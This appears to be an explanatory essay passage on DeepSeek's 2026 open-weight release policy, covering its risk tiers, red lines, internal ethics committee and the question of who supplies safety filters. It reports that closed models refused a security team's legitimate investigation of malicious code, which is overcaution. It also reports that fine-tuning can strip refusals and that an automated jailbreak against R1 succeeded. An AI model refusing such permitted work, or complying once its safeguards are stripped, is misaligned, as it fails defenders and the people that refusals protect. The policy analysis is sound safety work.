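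The accounts of the policy do not mention a test like OpenAI's, in which evaluators retrain the model for misuse. DeepSeek might include one in its red-line analysis. If it doesn't, its testing without a filter covers misuse by people who run the model as published but not by those who alter it, even though DeepSeek warned about fine-tuning in R1's ethics statement.

The tier thresholds also move as other models improve. In each area, a model is in L1 if it scores below the strongest open-weight model, in L2 if it matches or beats that model but scores below the frontier level, and in L3 if it reaches the frontier level. If the strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the frontier level is 80, a model that scores 60 falls into L2. Once DeepSeek or a rival releases that model's weights, the threshold for L2 rises to 60. A later model that scores 58 then falls into L1, although it would have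 needed the ethics committee's approval before the release.

A reasonable argument for this is that a model weaker than one already available gives an attacker little new. But a series of releases can raise the risk step by step without any single increase seeming large. DeepSeek says it records a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could reveal this problem if it does so for L1 models too.

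The red lines are meant to be fixed limits. Guancha's (观察者网) *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek took them from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They define an unacceptable risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement. Concordia AI, which helped write these limits, also assessed DeepSeek-V4-Pro at DeepSeek's request in November 2026.

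Outsiders would have trouble checking a decision to publish an L3 model, because DeepSeek records the safety margin internally. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's teams, though it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek does promise to publish a model card with each release that summarizes the evaluation results and explains why it released the model.

It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and used copies that users had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal.

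### Do refusals in open weights matter?

DeepSeek's policy and OpenAI's test both treat capability as the main limit on what an attacker can do. One could go further and argue that nobody should care much whether an open-weight model refuses:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can modify them.
2. Modification can remove the model's refusals.
3. Refusals in the weights therefore do not stop a determined user.
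4. It therefore matters little whether an open-weight model refuses.

In principle, anyone can modify an open-weight model, but doing so takes skill and hardware. Retraining full-size R1 needs far more computing power than most people have. However, once one person has modified a model and published the result, other users only need to find the altered copy and run it, or find a host that offers it.

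FAR.AI's work on R1 is good evidence for the second premise. Perplexity's R1 1776 is a public example, though Perplexity made it to undo political censorship. The premise also applies to closed models that customers can fine-tune, but the provider can monitor or withdraw fine-tuning access.

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the modified model may comply with a harmful request and still be of little use, unless someone also teaches it the missing material.

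The third step follows for users who can alter a model or are patient enough to find an altered one. It probably also holds for unmodified R1, since Cisco's automated attack succeeded on all 50 requests it tested.

The last step does not follow, because it assumes that only determined users matter. Most people use an open-weight model unmodified, often inside a product. A teenager who asks such a product about self-harm is not going to look for a modified copy. If the product's maker has not added a filter, the model's trained refusal is the only protection.

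The default behaviour of these open-weight models clearly reaches a lot of people. CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. Its later figures for Kimi K2 Thinking imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. Downloads don't measure the number of users, and one company's download may serve thousands of customers.

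How much refusals reduce harm depends on whether the harm comes from many users or a few. Suppose 1,000 people make a harmful request, and 50 of them would get a modified copy of the model if it refused. Better training that lowers the rate of unsafe replies from 25% to 5% for the other 950 prevents 190 harmful replies but doesn't stop the 50. That removes most of the harm training could prevent if the requests are for insults or crude scams, but nearly all the danger remains if a few of the 50 are capable of building a biological weapon.

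The argument is therefore largely right for the most severe harms, where a developer has to control what the model can do or not publish it, but it is wrong for common harms. R1's high rates of unsafe responses to direct requests matter mainly for these common harms, while its results under jailbreaks are weak evidence of what an expert with the weights could achieve.

A developer also cannot recall weights after releasing them. A first version with weak refusals may stay in use for years, which is a reason to get the defaults right before release. The case for testing for dangerous capabilities first is even stronger, because anyone who has the old weights keeps those capabilities after a better-trained successor is published.

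### The cost of refusing

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, was attacked in July 2026. Closed models blocked its work when it investigated, so it used open-weight models instead. An investigator may have to show a model malicious code and ask what it does, much as an attacker would when trying to improve the code. A filter that uses only the conversation has little information to distinguish the two.

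An open-weight model avoids this problem because the user decides which filters to run, if any. Investigators can also keep sensitive evidence on their own machines. DeepSeek similarly says in its 2026 policy that open weights let organisations control their own data, build defences to suit their needs and depend less on a single provider.

We cannot tell from one case how often refusals obstruct legitimate work or how often they stop an attack. But this case, like CAISI's exploit tasks, shows that a high refusal rate on cyber requests has drawbacks as well as benefits. Closed developers can reduce the drawbacks by giving verified security teams less restricted access, but this only helps a team under attack if it already has that access.

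### Who is responsible when another company hosts the model?

DeepSeek says the host should provide the filter. It gave this advice for R1, and Liu reports that the 2026 policy includes a warning that DeepSeek's server-side safeguards do not come with the weights. OpenAI similarly told developers using gpt-oss that they might need extra safeguards to match the protection in its own products. Microsoft and NVIDIA also tell companies that whoever runs the model is responsible for safeguards.

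Under Chinese law, a company that provides a service to the public in China is responsible for its content, even if another company trained the model. A host elsewhere follows its own country's laws.

Two companies can still each leave filtering to the other. One may host the bare model and sell access to a second, which builds an app for the public. The host may expect the app's maker to add a filter, while the maker assumes the host already has one. AppSOC's figures for R1 on Azure with the filters off suggest that customers there could choose the setting, which would make them partly responsible for it.

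A host also needs to know what it is protecting against. According to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6%, or about 31. Cheng reports that under DeepSeek's 2026 policy, its model cards will give hosts the information they need for safe deployment. DeepSeek's licences and terms of use are also meant to cover the four severe risks. The company says it will watch for public reports of problems after release and accept feedback, but it cannot directly see what happens on another company's servers.
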